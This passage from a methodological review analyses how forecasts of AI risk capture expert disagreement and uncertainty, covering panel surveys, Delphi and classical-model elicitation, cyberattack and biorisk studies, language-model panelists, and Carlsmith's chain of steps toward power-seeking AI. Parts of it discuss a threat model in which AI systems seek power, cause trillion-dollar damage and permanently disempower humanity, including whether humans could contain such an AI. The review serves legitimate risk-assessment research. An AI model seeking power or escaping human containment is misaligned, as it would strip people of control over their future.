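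Showing participants historical data may strengthen the effect. Karger and colleagues displayed it prominently beside each question and suggest that participants may have relied on it too much. A chart could pull everyone's best guess towards the same recent value without narrowing their ranges, because it also shows past ups and downs. The February comparison can't rule this out, because panelists may have seen the same charts. Researchers could test this by hiding the chart from a random half of participants.

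The processing probably contributed too. When the rough calculation is applied to the main study's economists, individual uncertainty accounts for 71% of the variance in growth forecasts for 2030, not 84%. A few very wide ranges could explain the difference, since they raise the average variance without affecting the medians. The removal of contradictory answers could also explain it, as could the 10% cap on growth, which limits how far apart best guesses can be. In the panel's first surveys, the fitted curve also determined more of each range, because the quantiles were closer to the middle.

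### Catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe under similar scenarios. The table gives the experts' medians. Its middle column shows the forecasts that assumed no scenario.

| Deadline | Slow progress | No scenario assumed | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
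| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the risk by about twelve for 2030 and by five for the later deadlines. The ratio may be lower for the later deadlines because AI that progresses slowly until 2030 still has decades to catch up. Faster AI also isn't the only cause of the increase, since a world with rapid progress by 2030 would probably differ in other ways, such as how strictly governments regulate.

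The institute's summary gives medians without the spread of answers around them, so it doesn't directly show how much disagreement remains within each scenario. The medians do suggest how much forecasts could differ because experts disagree about the pace of progress. In February, the median expert on the panel gave rapid progress a 20% chance. If the risk of catastrophe by 2100 is 10% under rapid progress and 5% overall, it must average 3.75% under slower progress. The middle half of the experts gave rapid progress between a 10% and a 30% chance. With these conditional risks, an expert who gave it 10% would forecast a 4.4% risk of catastrophe, and one who gave it 30% would forecast 5.6%.

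That difference is tiny compared with the disagreements found elsewhere. An expert certain of rapid progress would give only 10%, and one certain of slow progress would still give 2%. Anyone who forecasts 0.1% or 50% by 2100 must disagree with the median expert about what AI will do, or about how it will develop after 2030. In the 2023 debate between sceptics and concerned participants, the two sides' estimates were still about fiftyfold apart when both assumed explosive economic growth. Forecasters therefore very probably still disagree about catastrophe when they assume the same pace of progress, but measuring how much of the disagreement remains would require their individual answers.

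The panelists' written reasons explain some of the remaining disagreement. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first. They also disagreed about how far AI can be separated from other dangers. The median expert attributed 67% of all catastrophic risk this century to AI under rapid progress, compared with about 30% under slow progress. Those who gave AI a higher share thought it would play a part in nearly every route to catastrophe, while others saw the other dangers as largely independent of it.

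The panel's question about losses from cybercrime gives some indication of uncertainty within a scenario, which its single probabilities of catastrophe can't. The median expert expected losses reported to the FBI to reach $46 billion in 2031 under slow progress and $70 billion under rapid progress, with a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more under rapid progress. The $23 billion difference between the median and the upper quantile under rapid progress is about as large as the $24 billion difference between the medians for slow and rapid progress.

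The pace of AI progress affects some forecasts more than others. In the next survey, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median expert expected 1.65 million deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 under slow progress and 500,000 under rapid progress. Forecasts of the world's average life satisfaction in 2040 were mostly around 5.5 out of 10 under both scenarios. Experts with these views could therefore agree about life satisfaction even if they disagreed completely about AI's capabilities.

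A numerical score can be a clearer condition than a description. In the automated forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute launched in September 2026, four AI models predict the best score on an index of AI capabilities six months ahead, then forecast risks assuming a higher or lower score. When each model assumed its own 75% quantile for the score, the probability it gave for an AI catastrophe by 2030 typically rose by a factor of 1.42. However, the models' quantiles can differ, so they may assume different levels of capability. Separating disagreement about capabilities from disagreement about risk would require all four models to assume the same score.

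### Epidemics and test results

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study that made forecasts conditional on specific AI test results. Forty-six experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert's estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting by early 2026.

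Experts who make the same assumption about the test can still disagree about how much the skill would help an attacker, who would also need materials, equipment and a motive. The summary doesn't show how much they disagree, because its 95% confidence intervals describe only how precisely the study measured the median.

OpenAI's o3 model had reached this level by April 2025, though most participants thought AI would not do so until after 2030. If the risk is 1.5% when the condition holds and 0.3% overall, the condition can have a probability of at most 20%, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. An expert who gave the median answers and stood by the conditional forecast should therefore have raised the overall estimate to about 1.5% on learning of o3's result. The low starting estimate came at least partly from a mistake about AI's capabilities. Asking only for an overall probability would have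 hidden that mistake.

The study also asked about safeguards. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to carry out a dangerous laboratory procedure. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI models also had stronger protections against misuse and companies that sell synthetic genetic material had to screen customers and orders. Two experts who agree about the capability and its dangers could still give different overall forecasts if they disagree about whether companies and governments will adopt these safeguards. Specifying only AI's abilities doesn't remove that disagreement, so researchers need to specify the safeguards too. The Forecasting Research Institute's earlier conditional trees, which link several conditions in sequence, offer one way to do this.

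## Structured elicitation for particular AI risks

Researchers who study a single danger can describe it in more detail than a general panel can, and they often break it into steps for experts to judge separately. They usually collect the judgments through structured expert elicitation, a fixed procedure for recording what experts think and how unsure they are. Engineers have long used it for failures too rare to estimate from past cases. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) report in *Scalable Delphi* that several hundred experts estimated hundreds of quantities over several years for a 1990 assessment of five American nuclear plants.

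### Delphi, IDEA and the classical model

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Each expert reads the same briefing and answers alone, giving written reasons. A facilitator sends the experts an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, and they answer again. The rounds continue until the answers settle. A study with three rounds typically takes three to four months.

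Repeated Delphi rounds tend to pull best guesses together. If everyone moves to the group's median, disagreement between forecasters falls to zero, even if nobody has become more certain. Delphi also doesn't require experts to give ranges, so researchers who want to know how uncertain each expert is have to ask for them.

The IDEA protocol, a variant of Delphi, includes that question. The letters stand for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. As Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe it, experts first answer alone, then discuss their answers as a group, then revise them privately, and the researchers combine the revised answers. The discussion is for sharing evidence and clearing up ambiguities, and nobody has to reach a consensus. For each quantity, experts answer four questions:

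1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the true value lies between your lowest and highest values?

Researchers need the fourth answer, the expert's confidence in the range, to interpret the first two, which set its ends. Suppose two experts both give a range of 20% to 60% and a best guess of 40%, but one is 90% confident in the range and the other only 50%. If each expert's uncertainty follows a bell curve, the standard deviations are about 12 and 30 percentage points. Anyone who compared only the ranges would think the two were equally unsure.

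Neither procedure tests whether the ranges are any good. Roger Cooke's classical model does, by adding "seed questions" whose answers the researchers know and the experts don't. Experts give 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for every question. Over 20 seed questions, a perfectly calibrated expert should see about one true value fall below the 5% quantile, nine between the 5% and 50% quantiles, nine between the 50% and 95% quantiles, and one above. If sᵢ is the share of true values that fell in each of these four bins and pᵢ is the expected share, the mismatch is

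D = sum of sᵢ × ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch D at least this large by chance. With N seed questions, researchers calculate this probability by comparing 2ND with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Here are the scores of three invented experts.

| Expert | Below 5% | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above 95% | Calibration score |
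|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Jonas | 3 | 7 | 8 | 2 | 0.27 |
| Kira | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.00014 |

An expert's weight is this score multiplied by a measure of how narrow their ranges are, so that nobody can earn a high weight by giving uselessly wide ranges. Experts who score below a cut-off get no weight. If the three experts' ranges are equally narrow by this measure, Ines gets almost four times Jonas's weight, and Kira gets almost none because half the true values fell outside her 90% ranges.

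The classical model therefore corrects for experts whose ranges are too narrow and for those whose best guesses are consistently too high or too low. But its weights also change how much disagreement remains in the pooled distribution. With nearly 80% of the weight on Ines, the pool mostly reflects her opinion, however much Jonas and Kira disagree with her.

### What 272 experts said about 24 risks

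*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study that ran for three rounds in late 2025. It covered 24 risks, and the 272 experts rated only those they said they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. The study set a low threshold for catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

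The highest average was for "dangerous capabilities", which covers mass harm from AI that is good at things like deception, cyberattacks or designing weapons. Experts put an average of 21.5 points on catastrophe (95% confidence interval 16.9 to 26.4) assuming no new measures against AI risks, and about 12 assuming pragmatic, cost-effective measures.

That interval describes the precision of the average, not the range of expert opinion. Its width depends on how much the experts disagree and how many there are. A standard deviation of 13 points among 30 experts would produce about the same interval as a standard deviation of 27 points among 120 experts.

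Since 120 experts said they knew about dangerous capabilities, we can roughly estimate their disagreement from the 95% interval. A 95% interval is about 3.9 standard errors wide, so the standard error here is about 2.4 points. Multiplying by the square root of 120 gives a standard deviation of 27 points. The same calculation works for the other four risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Experts | Average chance of catastrophe | 95% interval | Implied standard deviation |
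|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% | 27 points |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% | 29 points |
| Centralisation of power | 80 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% | 29 points |
| Competition between developers | 68 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% | 20 points |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% | 20 points |

Some of these experts may not have answered, which would make the true figures lower. If only the 79% who completed all three rounds answered, the standard deviation for dangerous capabilities would be 24 points, still more than the average. Since nobody can answer below zero, many experts must have given low probabilities and a minority very high ones. Saeri and colleagues write that the experts "diverge sharply" on how much probability to give catastrophic outcomes.

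The standard deviation doesn't show whether the experts split into two camps. If 70% of them said 4% and the rest said 62%, the average and standard deviation would almost exactly match those for dangerous capabilities, and the median would be 4%. A smooth beta distribution with the same average and standard deviation has a median of about 9%. In either case, it would be misleading to say the typical expert expects a one-in-five chance of catastrophe.

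Dividing 100 points among levels also shows how uncertain each expert is, but averaging the answers hides this. Suppose two experts each put 50 points on substantial harm and 50 on catastrophe. They agree, and both are unsure. The averages would be the same if one put all 100 points on substantial harm and the other put all 100 on catastrophe, although the two would then be certain and disagree completely. Saeri and colleagues note that the averaged points covered both the middle levels and the top one, and suggest that the experts were unsure how bad the harm would be, but disagreement would produce the same pattern.

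The researchers have published the data, so anyone could calculate the average level and the spread for each expert, and then how much those spreads differ. The data might also show whether the rounds made the experts' answers more similar. After the first round, experts saw charts of everyone's answers, which may have moved their own answers towards the middle. But the survey also filled in each expert's previous answers, which made it easy to leave them unchanged.

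Some of the disagreement may come from experts interpreting the question differently. The top level covers ten kinds of harm, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have imagined different routes to it and that the thresholds may not be equally severe. An expert thinking about financial losses could foresee $100 billion in losses much sooner than one thinking about deaths would foresee a million. One expert asked whether to count all the deaths from a biased medical test or only those that would not have happened without it. Experts who agreed about every fact could still give different answers depending on which deaths they counted. The broad definition also makes the results hard to compare with the general panel's 0.3% for 2030.

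Because experts rated only the risks they knew about, comparing two risks often means comparing different, self-selected groups of people. However, all 272 experts could choose three top concerns. The most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got votes from 26.8% of them, compared with the 12.5% each risk would have got if they had chosen at random. So the experts shared some priorities, but no single risk was a top concern for most of them.

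### Two groups in one workshop

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has run smaller studies of cyberattacks. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour pilot workshop about a criminal group that tries to create malware to use against a large company. Without AI, the group has a 25% chance of success. Experts estimated the group's chance of success if it had help from an AI model, given the hardest puzzle the model could solve in Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. They made estimates for five puzzles, which had taken the fastest human teams between seven minutes and five and a half hours.

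The researchers invited twenty experts. Seven answered all the questions, and two others left after an hour. The researchers later learned from conversations that two of the seven had misread the question, and excluded their answers. The published answers for the fourth puzzle therefore come from only five people, who had discussed it in two groups.

| Group | Before discussion | After discussion |
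|---|---|---|
| A | 40%, 55%, 60% | 55%, 60%, 60% |
| B | 32%, 35% | 33%, 33% |

Discussion brought the members of each group closer together but increased the gap between the groups' averages from 18 percentage points to 25. A researcher who ran only group A would have reported near-agreement on 58%, and one who ran only group B, complete agreement on 33%. Five people are too few to show how common this is, and the gap narrowed slightly on the two previous puzzles. But this result is a good reason to run more than one group before treating agreement after a Delphi discussion as evidence.

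The groups disagreed about what a model's success at solving puzzles proves. Group A thought a model that could solve hard puzzles would help criminals a great deal, because many of them have limited technical skills. Group B replied that each puzzle is an isolated problem, while real malware development is messy, and that few criminals know how to use a model well. More puzzles wouldn't settle this disagreement. Murray and colleagues instead recommend experiments that measure how much better people do at realistic tasks with AI.

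Discussion seems to have fixed at least one misunderstanding. On the easiest puzzle, one member of group B started at 75% and dropped to 30% after discussion, while the other two had started at about 25%. But participants kept asking how well the company defended itself, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the puzzle reliably or only once. The experts who remained after the exclusions may still have been answering slightly different questions. Because the pilot collected single probabilities, it can't show whether group B's members were sure of their 33%.

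### Asking nine experts for ranges

SaferAI's next study used all four IDEA questions. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) approached 43 cybersecurity experts, nine of whom took part. These experts estimated how AI would affect ransomware attacks on small companies, including the number of attackers, how often each would attack, the chance of success at each step, and the damage. Each estimate assumed one of five levels of AI capability.

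The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while a quantity has no upper limit. Disagreement about quantities also grew as the AI became more capable. Some answers looked careless. One expert gave a value that was a third of the figure for a world without AI, and another gave the same answer for every capability level.

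The researchers also tested whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. They reasoned that someone who disagrees with equally well-informed colleagues should be less sure. The correlation between width and distance ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with an average of 0.38.

The correlation can't show whose ranges were too narrow, though. It uses only the rank order of the widths, so it would be the same if an expert had made every range half as wide. It also leaves out each expert's confidence in the range, which is the answer to IDEA's fourth question. As Murray and colleagues point out, the whole group may also be far from the truth, in which case an outlier with a narrow range could be right.

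### How the ranges enter a risk model

The researchers fit a curve to each expert's answers for each part of the attack. They treat the best guess as the peak of the curve, because people asked for a best guess tend to give the most likely value. For probabilities they use beta distributions. For quantities they use a related curve, the PERT distribution, whose mean is

(lowest point + 4 × peak + highest point) / 6

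The lowest and highest points are the ends of the fitted curve, which the researchers choose to match the expert's range and stated confidence. Suppose one expert's curve for the number of attackers runs from 10 to 200 and peaks at 30, which gives a mean of 55. A second expert has the same lowest point and best guess, but a highest point of 500, which gives a mean of 105. The difference in width alone almost doubles the expected number of attackers, and therefore the expected damage.

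A computer then picks an expert at random, draws a value from each of that expert's curves, and calculates the yearly damage. Repeating this many times produces a pooled distribution of damage. Every expert is equally likely to be picked, so the study doesn't use Cooke's weights.

Each draw uses only one expert's answers, and this affects the result. Suppose one expert expects 10 successful attacks at $1 million each, and another expects 100 at $10 million each. Their totals are $10 million and $1 billion, which average $505 million. If the computer instead combined one expert's number of attacks with the other's damage per attack in half the draws, the average would fall to about $303 million, and those draws would describe a future that neither expert expects.

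Murray and colleagues say in their methodology that the ranges describe an expert's uncertainty "within the bounds of the model". An expert who thinks the model leaves out an important kind of attack therefore can't record that doubt in the ranges. The ranges also don't include ordinary variation. An expert could be sure of the average number of attacks per year and still expect many more in some years than in others.

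### Language models as panelists

Giving fifty estimates with written reasons takes an expert a lot of time, so several researchers have tried using language models instead. SaferAI had one model play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. Its probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the humans did.

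Lorenz and Fritz automated the whole Delphi process, with one model playing both the five experts and the facilitator. To check the results, they had these simulated panels estimate known scores of AI systems on three cybersecurity tests. The panels were much better at best guesses than at judging their own uncertainty. For the two leading models used, both from 2025, the best guesses were off by an average of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. But the ranges the panelists considered plausible contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the test.

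The models' accuracy also depended on familiar names. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the AI systems and the test, the correlation between estimated and true scores became slightly negative on two of the three tests. The models were evidently using information they already had about those systems. They have no comparable information about how often unfamiliar kinds of attack will succeed.

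Simulated experts' estimates depend more on which model plays the expert than on which expert it plays. In a rerun of SaferAI's nine-expert study, experts played by the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points before seeing the facilitator's summary and by 0.5 points afterwards. When different models played the same expert, they differed by 4.8 points before and 4.4 after. A panel that uses only one model will therefore appear to agree far more than one that uses several. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the differences between models and by the first-round answers, because later rounds reduce disagreement without necessarily adding knowledge.

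Language models are more useful for finding flaws in a question. In the same rerun, most of the simulated experts gave surprisingly low estimates of ransom payments. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay a ransom, and the average payment is $550,000. The simulated experts' reasoning showed that they had multiplied the two figures to get $165,000 per attack, but the question was about the amount paid by victims who pay. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, one model's estimates were within 6% of the human median. Researchers could use a trial run like this to find ambiguities before consulting human experts.

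Rerunning a panel with new evidence also shows how much its estimates change, which directly tests their resilience. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated an older study of melting ice sheets and added more recent observations to the briefing, one model's median estimates of sea-level rise fell by 11% to 28%. Unlike human experts, who would remember their earlier answers, a model can be rerun without access to them.

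### The shortage of known answers

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed what prevents these methods from becoming more reliable. One major problem is the lack of outcomes to compare with the estimates. Sources often disagree about how much damage a past attack did, and vulnerability databases usually don't record whether AI was involved. It will also become harder to tell how much AI adds to the risk, because soon few attackers will work without it.

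Forecasts about cyberattacks are among the easier ones to check, because attacks happen every day. But attackers rarely publicise their failures and victims often hide successful attacks, so nobody knows what fraction succeed. SaferAI asks about the chance of success at each of several levels of AI capability. Those estimates are even harder to check, because once criminals have better models, nobody can observe what they would have achieved with worse ones.

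Murray and colleagues tested part of the process in a small experiment. They secretly changed three of the twelve baseline probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert for review, and the expert objected to all three. The result is reassuring about estimates for a world without AI, where reviewers have experience to draw on, but it doesn't show that experts can recognise a wrong estimate for AI systems that don't exist yet.

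Cooke's seed questions would be a stronger test, and researchers could draw many from cybersecurity. They could ask experts to forecast next year's total ransom payments, the number of new vulnerabilities, or the score of the next leading AI model on a hacking test. Within a year, the researchers would know whose ranges were too narrow and could weight the experts accordingly. For a catastrophe that kills a million people, the seed questions would have to be about much smaller events, and skill at forecasting those might not carry over.

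## Quantitative models with uncertain inputs

SaferAI's studies break a cyberattack into steps and combine experts' estimates for each one. Forecasters can break down existential risk in the same way. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives the best-known version, a chain of six steps that must all happen by 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at powerful tasks such as scientific research, make plans in pursuit of goals, and understand how power would help them.
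2. People have strong incentives to build these systems.
3. It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than systems that will but still look attractive to use.
4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. The loss of power is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of humanity's future.

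Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so the chance of the whole chain is the product of the six. Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, asked a dozen people to review the report and give their own probabilities. The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked 21 superforecasters to do the same. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023) gives the group's final medians. The table compares these medians with the probabilities that three of the reviewers gave.

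| Step | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Aschenbrenner | Lifland | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible | 65% | 80% | 25% | 65% | 77% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 90% | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment harder | 40% | 58% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar damage | 65% | 25% | 65% | 90% | 90% |
| 5. Loss of power | 40% | 5% | 20% | 80% | 95% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 50% | 95% | 98% |
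| Product of the steps | 5% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 30% | 44% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% | 0.5% | 30% | 65% |

### Where the estimates part

Carlsmith and the superforecasters nearly agree about the chance that power-seeking AI will cause a trillion dollars of damage. Multiplying the first four steps gives 13.5% for Carlsmith and 10.4% for the superforecasters. They disagree about what would happen next, with the last two steps multiplying to 38% for Carlsmith and 2% for the superforecasters. To resolve this disagreement, they would need evidence about whether people could regain control after a disaster of that size, since evidence about when powerful AI will arrive would do little to narrow it.

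Part of the remaining gap is about values. Carlsmith considers the sixth step largely philosophical, and gives this as one reason not to defer to the superforecasters. Carlsmith also found their written arguments mostly unpersuasive, and became only somewhat more sceptical of the original estimate. Carlsmith had already raised that estimate from 5% to more than 10% by May 2022, before these results.

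The superforecasters' overall estimate is five times the product of their medians. This can happen even when everyone multiplies correctly, because the median of the products needn't equal the product of the medians.

The reviewers' overall estimates ranged from 0.00002%, from David Thorstad, to more than 77%, from Nate Soares. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares agrees that the risk is at least 5% but considers that number much too low. Nine reviewers gave a probability for every step. Thorstad's were so low on two steps that they would dominate the variance, so it is more informative to look at the other eight reviewers. Taking logarithms turns each product of probabilities into a sum, which lets us divide the variance of the eight totals among the steps. The disagreement is spread across several steps. Steps 3 and 5 each account for about a quarter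 of the variance, step 1 for a fifth, and step 2, which concerns incentives, for less than 2%.

The multi-step format may also affect the answers. Carlsmith warns that people may fail to imagine what the world would be like if the earlier steps had happened, and may avoid probabilities close to 100%, so that each extra step lowers the result. Daniel Kokotajlo's answers in the table may be an example, since his steps multiply to 44% but his overall estimate was 65%. Carlsmith would also add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't follow these steps. To check whether the number of steps mattered, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three steps instead of six and still got about 5%, but concedes that someone already used to the six-step version isn't a good test subject.

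Carlsmith's report also gives some idea of one person's uncertainty. Low and high values for the steps produced results from about 1% to about 40%, and Carlsmith's central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on mood and which considerations came to mind. Small changes compound because the six probabilities are multiplied together, so lowering each by a quarter would cut the result from 5% to 0.9%.

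### Replacing each number with a distribution

*'Dissolving' AI Risk* (Bates, 2022), a contest entry also posted under the name Froolow, argues that forecasters go wrong by multiplying point estimates. Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The survey used a version of Carlsmith's chain that assumed AGI would be invented, set no deadline and excluded deliberate misuse. Multiplying the average answers for the steps gave an 18.7% chance of catastrophe.

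Bates then used a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had developed to estimate how many alien civilisations exist. A computer picks a respondent's answer at random, separately for each of the six steps, then multiplies the six answers. Bates repeated this 5,000 times. The risk was below 3% in just over half of the simulations and 50% or more in about 5%. The geometric mean of the odds, converted back to a probability, was 1.6%.

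A smaller example shows why most of the products are so low. Suppose each of six steps has a probability of either 0.1 or 0.9, decided by a separate fair coin toss.

| Steps with a probability of 0.1 | Chance of this result | Product of the six |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 64 | 53% |
| One | 6 in 64 | 5.9% |
| Two | 15 in 64 | 0.66% |
| Three | 20 in 64 | 0.07% |
| Four or more | 22 in 64 | Under 0.01% |

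The median product is 0.07%, but the mean is 1.6%, more than twenty times higher. The match with Bates's 1.6% is a coincidence, because Bates's figure isn't a mean. More than half of the mean comes from the one case in 64 where every step is at 0.9. A high probability at one step can't make up for a low one at another, because multiplying by even 100% doesn't raise the product.

This skew doesn't lower the mean. When the steps are independent, the mean of the products equals the product of the steps' means, here 0.5 multiplied by itself six times. A commenter pointed out that the same should be true of the survey. When Bates checked, the product of the steps' means was 9.7%, and the mean of the simulations was about the same.

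The choice of average therefore explains the fall from 18.7% to 1.6%. Bates got the first figure by averaging the answers for each step with the geometric mean of the odds, which gives great weight to answers close to 100%. Bates got the second by applying the same average to the simulated products, where it gives great weight to results close to zero.

### Which average to act on

Several commenters objected that anyone deciding how to act should use the mean, which is Kyburg's rule for pricing a bet. The simulations show why 1.6% is too low. In 7.6% of them, the risk was above 35%, and those cases alone contribute at least 2.7 percentage points (7.6% of 35%) to the overall chance of catastrophe.

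Bates replied that both averages can plausibly be defended, but that the distribution matters more than either. Suppose you buy a house in a neighbourhood where one house in ten catches fire each year. A builder then tells you that houses wired by a certain electrician have a 50% chance of fire, and the others about 1%. You would want to find out who wired yours, then either replace the wiring or save money on insurance. Similarly, Bates thinks funders should prepare separate strategies for a low-risk and a high-risk world, and spend more on finding out which they are in.

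This is a good reason to do research, but it doesn't support the 1.6% figure. Until you know who wired the house, 10% is still the right figure for pricing the insurance. The argument also depends on people being able to discover the split. As another commenter noted, the same 10% can be split into higher and lower risks in many ways, and not every split is useful for decisions.

Bates's suggestion about where to look is more convincing. The low-risk and high-risk simulations differed most clearly in how likely humans were to contain an AI trying to take power. Bates's self-described experts also differed from the whole sample mainly on that step, giving the AI an average 76% chance of success, compared with 57% for the whole sample. The same step accounts for the largest part of the gap between Carlsmith and the superforecasters.

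### Steps that move together

The simulation assumes that the answers on different steps are independent. In the coin example, suppose instead that a single toss sets all six steps. The product is then either 53% or one in a million, and its mean is about 27% instead of 1.6%, even though the probabilities for each step haven't changed.

People's answers to different steps tend to be correlated. Someone who thinks AI will be easy to align may also expect developers to notice problems early and fix them. For the eight reviewers of Carlsmith's report, the product of each reviewer's answers averages 12.6%. If we shuffle the answers to each step among the reviewers, as Bates's simulation does, the average falls to 7.8%.

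Bates called this the strongest argument against using the method for AI risk, but thought the conclusions would still hold. In the survey, the correlations were mostly confined to the step about alignment, and merging some of the steps still left many low-risk worlds. Bates also multiplied each respondent's six answers together instead of mixing answers from different people. This raised the geometric mean of the odds from 1.6% to 2.3%, which Bates considered small compared with an uncertainty spanning orders of magnitude.

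But the same check raised the mean from 9.6% to 17.3%, close to the 18.7% that the essay was meant to correct. Correlation barely changes the geometric mean. In the coin example, when the steps all move together instead of independently, the geometric mean rises only from 0.07% to 0.11%, while the mean rises seventeenfold. How much correlation seems to matter therefore depends on which average someone uses.

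The low-risk worlds also depend on a small number of answers. By Bates's count, ten of the 42 respondents gave a total of 19 step probabilities below 10%. Because each simulation takes its answer to each step from a different person, more than a third of the simulations contain at least one of these low answers, though fewer than a quarter of the respondents gave one. In response to a commenter's question, Bates reran the simulation without the highest and lowest tenth of answers to each step, and the geometric mean rose to about 7%.

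### Many people's answers as one person's uncertainty

Nobody in the survey gave a range. The spread Bates used in the simulation came from disagreement between forecasters, and the essay presents the result as uncertainty about which world we live in.

One commenter pointed out that people who are sure that 50% is right would produce the same simulation as people who are torn between 1% and 99%. Some respondents told Bates that they had complicated views, with two separate peaks, which they could not record on the form.

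Bates accepted that treating a survey of this community as a reliable distribution of the risk was probably the weakest part of the essay, but replied that any group with uncertainty spanning an order of magnitude or more would produce the same skew. That is true if each person is uncertain and the steps are independent. It doesn't follow if each person has a firm view and they disagree with each other, because the simulation then consists mostly of combinations that nobody believes, such as Aschenbrenner's view of timelines with Kokotajlo's view of alignment. SaferAI's method avoids such combinations by using one expert per draw.

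### Wrong inputs or a wrong structure

Bates's simulation varies the inputs to the chain but keeps its structure fixed. It therefore covers uncertainty about which numbers to enter, but not structural uncertainty, which is about whether the model connects the right things in the right way. Whether the steps are independent is a structural question. In the coin example, changing the assumption about independence raised the mean from 1.6% to 27% with the same inputs.

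Critics of both Carlsmith and Bates make the same objection as Teshi in the 2023 debate, that the chain lists what has to go wrong for humanity to lose but omits what has to go right for it to survive. If there were a second route to catastrophe, independent of the six steps and with a probability of 10%, Carlsmith's 5% would become 14.5%, because humanity would have to escape both routes. No distribution over the original six inputs would show that this route was missing.

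Bates distinguished the two kinds of uncertainty but left structural uncertainty for a later essay, because Bates had found only one published model with a probability for every step. A commenter asked for several models with different structures, weighted by how plausible experts find them. Bates agreed that structure needed investigating but expected that this could lower the estimate as well as raise it. Averaging several models this way applies the same idea as the model-error formula, but specifies some of the ways the first model could be wrong.

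### Forecasters who share a model

Models of AI timelines offer a cleaner comparison, because several people have put their own inputs into the same model. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who both reviewed Carlsmith's report, now work at the AI Futures Project, whose *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates how AI improves and how it then speeds up its own development. In January 2026, each gave a range for when superintelligence would arrive. Both ranges spanned well over a century and they largely overlapped, so the disagreement between the two forecasters was much smaller than the uncertainty in either forecast.

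The project's other main milestone is the "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, and that Lifland's moved by a similar amount. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave these forecasts, which assume that AI development goes as fast as technically feasible.

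| Author | 10% quantile | 50% quantile | 90% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland's and Kokotajlo's medians are only 26 months apart, but Lifland's range is 43 years wide and Kokotajlo's is just over three. This is disagreement about uncertainty, and a survey of best guesses would have missed most of it. The comparison again depends on the scale. In years, Lifland's range is almost twice as wide as Brendan Halstead's. But if we measure waiting times from August 2026 as ratios, both ranges span a factor of more than fifty, while Kokotajlo's spans a factor of nine.

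Individual uncertainty accounts for about 90% of the pooled variance when the forecasts are roughly approximated as bell curves on that logarithmic scale. Three colleagues who built a model together are a poor guide to how much experts disagree in general, but they show that people who share a model, data and an office can still differ in how confident they are.

### How the inputs change the date

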